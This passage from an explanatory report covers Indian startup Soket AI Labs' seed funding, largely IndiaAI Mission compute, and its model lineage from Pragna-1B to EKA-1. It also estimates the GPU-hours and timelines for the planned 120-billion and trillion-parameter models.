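In July 2025, CERT-In also published guidelines for an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into an AI system, including its models, data and software libraries. The guidelines are for government bodies, essential services and software companies, which covers most of Soket's intended customers. These customers can fill in much of the list from the files they download, but they would have to ask Soket about the training data, because it has published only a broad description of the 13-trillion-token corpus.

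## Funding and plans for larger models

Soket announced a $27 million seed round on 1 December 2026. About $6 million of it is private money, and the other $21 million or so is computing power and storage from the IndiaAI Mission. Soket plans to release a model with 120 billion parameters in the first quarter of 2027 and to attempt one with a trillion parameters in the second half of that year. The smaller model could be ready on time if its main training run has started or starts very soon. The larger model would need either several times as many GPUs or much more efficient training software.

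### Who contributed what

The split between computing and cash comes from the unsigned item on 中财网, which doesn't name its source. The item appeared almost eight hours before Business Standard's story on the round, so it must be based on something else, most likely an interview with a founder.

Pennant, a banking-software company, said in a press release on 18 November that it was investing $2 million and that its combined investment with Bajaj Finance was $4 million. This makes the split more believable, because it fits a private total of $6 million, which would leave about $2 million for the other two investors. Evertiq's account of the round has the fullest list of investors.

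| Investor | Contribution | How the figure is known |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | about $21 million in computing and storage | 中财网 |
| Pennant Technologies | $2 million | Pennant's press release |
| Bajaj Finance, for Finserv Intelligence | $2 million | Subtraction from the $4 million |
| Finvolve and India Accelerator | about $2 million together | Subtraction from the $6 million |

中财网 also reports that Soket has access to 1,536 H100 GPUs, is in talks to raise over $200 million, and has set dates for its larger models. No other account of the funding round gives these details, so they are less certain than the investment figures.

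### What it means to invest computing time

The Mission gives Soket time on GPUs that belong to cloud companies, whereas investors in an ordinary seed round give a company money it can spend on whatever it needs. Yotta, NextGen and E2E had installed the most GPUs by June 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. Soket can use the GPU time to train models but not to pay salaries, and it won't own the chips afterwards.

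The $21 million is also hard to interpret without a price per GPU-hour. If all of it went on computing, it would pay for 1,536 GPUs for about 570 days at $1 per GPU-hour, 285 days at $2 or 190 days at $3. Some of the money may already have been spent. Soket AI acknowledges the Mission's funding on the first page of the EKA-1 report, so the government's support began before the round was announced. At $2 per GPU-hour, EKA-1's final training run would account for about $1.6 million.

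Figures for Sarvam, the first company the Mission chose, are just as hard to compare. The Press Information Bureau puts Sarvam's financial and computing support at about 247 crore rupees, or $26 million, not much more than Soket's. But Lokmat Times reports that Sarvam secured 4,096 H100s and nearly 99 crore rupees in GPU subsidies. That is about $2,600 per GPU, against almost $14,000 for Soket. One figure is probably what the government had paid so far and the other the full value of an allocation, since the Mission is unlikely to have subsidized Soket at five times the rate.

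Business Standard, Evertiq and VCCircle all report that the Mission led the round, which suggests that it gets shares in return for the computing, but none of them mentions a stake or any conditions. For example, if the round valued Soket at $100 million, including the new investment, and the computing counted as equity, the new investors would own 27 per cent of the company, with the government holding most of that. If the computing were a grant, the other new investors would own 6 per cent and the government would own nothing. Owning shares would let taxpayers gain if Soket succeeded, but it would also make the government part-owner of a company whose models its own departments might buy.

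Conditions on the funding could matter as much as shares. A government might require a company to publish its model's weights, keep its headquarters in India or finish a model of a certain size. Soket has published EKA-1's weights, but that alone doesn't show that the government required it to.

### Two years of refusals

Soket spent two years looking for venture capital to build foundation models before it received government support, according to 中财网. Most investors preferred companies that build applications on existing models, and they had little confidence in a large model made in India.

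Soket began in 2019 with a data exchange for smart cities and turned to language models after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited India, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Soket AI Labs Becomes the First Indian Startup to Build Solutions*. Altman visited in June 2023, and the government selected Soket in May 2025. In between, Soket relied on start-up programmes run by NVIDIA and Amazon, and on a GPU cluster in Pune belonging to C-DAC, a government computing centre. Its list of investors includes no large venture capital firm.

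Funding for Indian AI has since increased, but only for a few companies. IANS's *India AI funding nearly doubles to record $1.6 billion in Jan-Sep* (2026) attributes the record to a handful of large deals, while the number of funding rounds fell. One of those deals was Sarvam's $234 million round in June, which valued it at $1.5 billion. Of that, $150 million came from HCLTech, an IT services company that will develop models with Sarvam for its own clients, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). Pennant and Bajaj Finance are similar investors on a smaller scale, because both could use Soket's models in their own businesses.

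Investors had reason to turn Soket down. Google, Alibaba and others give away models that beat EKA-1 on most of Soket's own tests, so it is hard to charge much for a model of this size. EKA-1 shows that Soket can build a foundation model, and uncertainty about that must have been a large part of the doubt in 2023. But the model is not yet evidence that anyone will pay for one, and Soket had no paying customers when it announced the round.

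### From Pragna-1B to a trillion parameters

Soket's first language model, Pragna-1B, came out in 2024. It has 1.25 billion parameters, works in Hindi, Gujarati, Bengali and English, and handles up to 2,048 tokens at once. Training took six months, including many experiments with other models, and Upperwal's speaker profile in Analytics India Magazine lists the budget as $100,000. The 8,000 GPU-hours for training would have cost $16,000 at $2 an hour, so most of the budget probably went on experiments, data and staff. At the time, Upperwal wanted to keep all of Soket's generative models small.

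| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragna-1B | 2024 | 1.25 billion | 150 billion | about 8,000 (A100) |
| EKA-1 | November–December 2026 | 26.3 billion | 6.5 trillion | about 794,000 (H100) |
| Next model | planned for January–March 2027 | 120 billion | 6.5 trillion (assumed) | 3.6 million (estimate) |
| Later model | attempt planned for July–December 2027 | 1 trillion | 6.5 trillion (assumed) | 30 million (estimate) |

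On 30 May 2025, the government selected Soket to build the 120-billion-parameter model, according to Financial Express' *After Sarvam, three more startups join India AI mission* (2025). A release in the first quarter of 2027 would come 19 to 22 months after that selection. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* (2025) gives the end of 2025 as the expected date for Sarvam's model but gives no date for Soket's, so it is unclear how far Soket is behind its original schedule. Sarvam unveiled its models in February 2026, also later than expected.

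A shortage of GPUs may explain part of the wait. In mid-June 2025, two weeks after Soket's selection, cloud companies had installed only about half of the 34,333 GPUs the Mission had approved. According to Lokmat Times, the Mission had paid out 111 crore rupees in GPU subsidies by the time of a Sarvam launch. Sarvam had received nearly 99 crore of that, leaving about 12 crore, or $1.3 million, for everyone else. Soket therefore probably got most of its computing time fairly late.

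Building EKA-1 first was a sensible use of that time, because a 120-billion-parameter model would need less than five times as many GPU-hours as EKA-1, compared with more than 400 times as many as Pragna-1B.

### How EKA-1 could help train its successor

Business Standard reports that Soket is already using EKA-1 to train a much larger model for mathematics, code and advanced reasoning. This is presumably the 120-billion-parameter model, although the article doesn't give its size. "Using" could refer to several different methods.

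The simplest is to have EKA-1 write training text. For mathematics and code, software can check the results, so EKA-1 doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt. If it tries eight times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct solution is:

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

Soket could train the larger model on only the correct solutions. In practice, the attempts aren't independent, because a model that makes a mistake on a problem is likely to repeat it. Some solutions also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a program that checks only the answer will accept them.

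EKA-1 could also translate text. NVIDIA used a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model for its Indian-language translations in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. That model is only slightly larger than EKA-1, so a model of this size can do the work, though Soket would still have to check that EKA-1's translations are good enough. EKA-1 could also grade web pages so that Soket can drop the bad ones, and each grade requires only a short answer.

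In distillation, the larger model learns to match the probabilities that EKA-1 gives to every possible next token. If EKA-1 gives "loan" 60 per cent and "credit" 35 per cent, the larger model learns that both are reasonable, whereas the text alone would show only one of them. Distillation is easiest when both models have the same tokenizer. Copying a weaker model does not train the larger one to surpass it, so Soket would have to rely on other training for further improvement.

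Soket could instead build the new model partly out of EKA-1's parameters. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this for a model with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. Its developers kept the previous Solar model's tokenizer, number of layers and vector length, raised the number of experts from 128 to 320, and then transferred selected weights from the old model. They had to keep the same vocabulary to reuse the token vectors. If EKA-1's experts hold about 93 per cent of its parameters, as Nemotron 3 Nano's do, Soket would need roughly 620 experts per layer to reach 120 billion parameters this way.

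Soket is most likely to use EKA-1 to generate training text, because this method works with any design it chooses for the larger model. But EKA-1 is an odd choice for generating mathematics text, since it ranked seventh of eight models in that subject in Soket's own comparison. Gemma or Qwen would produce more correct solutions in the same computing time. However, Soket needs nobody's permission to use EKA-1, and using it would let the company more truthfully call its next model Indian.

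Size alone won't make EKA-1's successor good. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes another sparse model with 120 billion parameters, and one with 9 billion. The larger model's code samples include a correct Fibonacci function, and the smaller model completed a correct merge sort. Both are textbook exercises, so they don't show what the larger model gains from its additional 111 billion parameters. Soket will need to run harder tests on both EKA-1 and its successor.

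### Can Soket finish the 120-billion model by March?

Soket's figures for EKA-1 allow a rough estimate, which is not a forecast from the company. It assumes that the new model:

- uses the same share of its parameters for each token as EKA-1, which makes about 16 billion active
- trains on 6.5 trillion tokens
- gets as much work out of each GPU as EKA-1 did

The GPU-hours then grow in proportion to the parameters, and the run takes:

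$$\frac{794{,}000 \times (120 / 26.3)}{1{,}536 \times 24} \approx 98 \text{ days}$$

A run that began on 3 November, when MeitY announced EKA-1, would end on 9 February. One that began on 1 December would end on 9 March. To finish by the end of March, Soket has to start by 23 December, which would leave no time for fine-tuning. It could save time by releasing the model before reinforcement learning, as it did with EKA-1.

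Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Days |
|---|---|
| None | 98 |
| Active parameters stay at 3.6 billion (more experts, still six per token) | 22 |
| 6 per cent of parameters active, as in Solar Open 2 | 43 |
| GPUs work at 12.5 per cent of capacity, as for Pragna-1B | 39 |
| Only 896 GPUs, as for EKA-1 | 168 |
| 13 trillion tokens | 197 |
| 25 trillion tokens, as for Nemotron 3 Nano | 378 |

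The token count is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Other developers trained models of EKA-1's size on 10 to 27 trillion tokens, and a larger model can learn more from additional text. With 13 trillion tokens, a run that began on 3 November would last until 19 May and miss the target. Soket could use fewer tokens if it reused EKA-1's weights, since the new model would not have to learn everything again.

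A sparser design could shorten Soket's training run. Recent large models tend to use a smaller share of their parameters for each token than EKA-1 does. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super has the same total number of parameters as Soket's planned model but only 12 billion active ones. With that many active parameters, Soket's run would take 72 days. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because a sparser model can leave the GPUs idle more of the time.

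Soket may use its GPUs more or less efficiently for the larger model than it did for EKA-1. By the same rule of thumb as for EKA-1, Pragna-1B's training used about 12.5 per cent of its A100s' theoretical capacity, compared with 5 per cent for EKA-1 on H100s. Soket has thus been more efficient before, though with a small and much simpler model, and it has had time since EKA-1's run to find out where the GPUs were idle. But at 16 bits, the weights of a 120-billion-parameter model need 240 GB, three times the memory of one H100, and the gradients and the optimizer's running averages need more. Soket has to divide the model among more GPUs, which then spend more time exchanging data, and a larger cluster breaks down more often.

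Soket may not have all 1,536 GPUs available for the run. It still has to finish EKA-1's reinforcement learning, and it needs computing time for experiments and for any training text that EKA-1 generates.

Cost is less of a problem. The 98-day run would use 3.6 million GPU-hours and, at $2 an hour, cost about $7 million, a third of the Mission's contribution. The $6 million from private investors would not have covered it.

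### The trillion-parameter attempt and the next round

Business Standard reports that Project EKA aims to build trillion-parameter models for agents that work on mathematics, code and reasoning. Under EKA-1's assumptions, one such model would need 30 million GPU-hours, which is 819 days on 1,536 GPUs. Finishing within six months would take about 6,800 GPUs, or 18 per cent of the Mission's pool of 38,000.

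A realistic design would be much sparser. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025 after training it on 15.5 trillion tokens, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. At EKA-1's efficiency, the same run would take Soket 457 days with its present allocation of 1,536 GPUs, or six months with about 3,800, slightly fewer than Sarvam received. If Soket could raise its GPUs' utilisation to the 18 per cent that the Allen Institute for AI reached with the much smaller OLMoE, its present allocation could finish the run in a little over four months. Better training software could therefore help Soket more than doubling or tripling its cluster, although 18 per cent utilisation is harder to reach with a model this large.

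The reported talks are for over $200 million, which is more than seven times the seed round and over 30 times its private portion. If Soket spent half of $200 million on GPUs at $2 an hour, it would get 50 million GPU-hours, almost three times what the Kimi K2-sized run would need. Soket has 20 people and will need more engineers for a model of this size. The other half could pay for them, which GPU time from the government can't do.

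The talks may fail, and $200 million is a large sum for a company without paying customers to raise. Sarvam had already released models with 30 and 105 billion parameters when it raised a similar sum. If Soket releases a good 120-billion-parameter model on time, it will be in a comparable position. A delay would also hurt the fundraising, because investors would have to judge a trillion-parameter plan by EKA-1 alone. 中财网 says only that Soket plans to attempt a trillion-parameter model in the second half of 2027, so Soket could start training then and finish in 2028 without departing from its plan.
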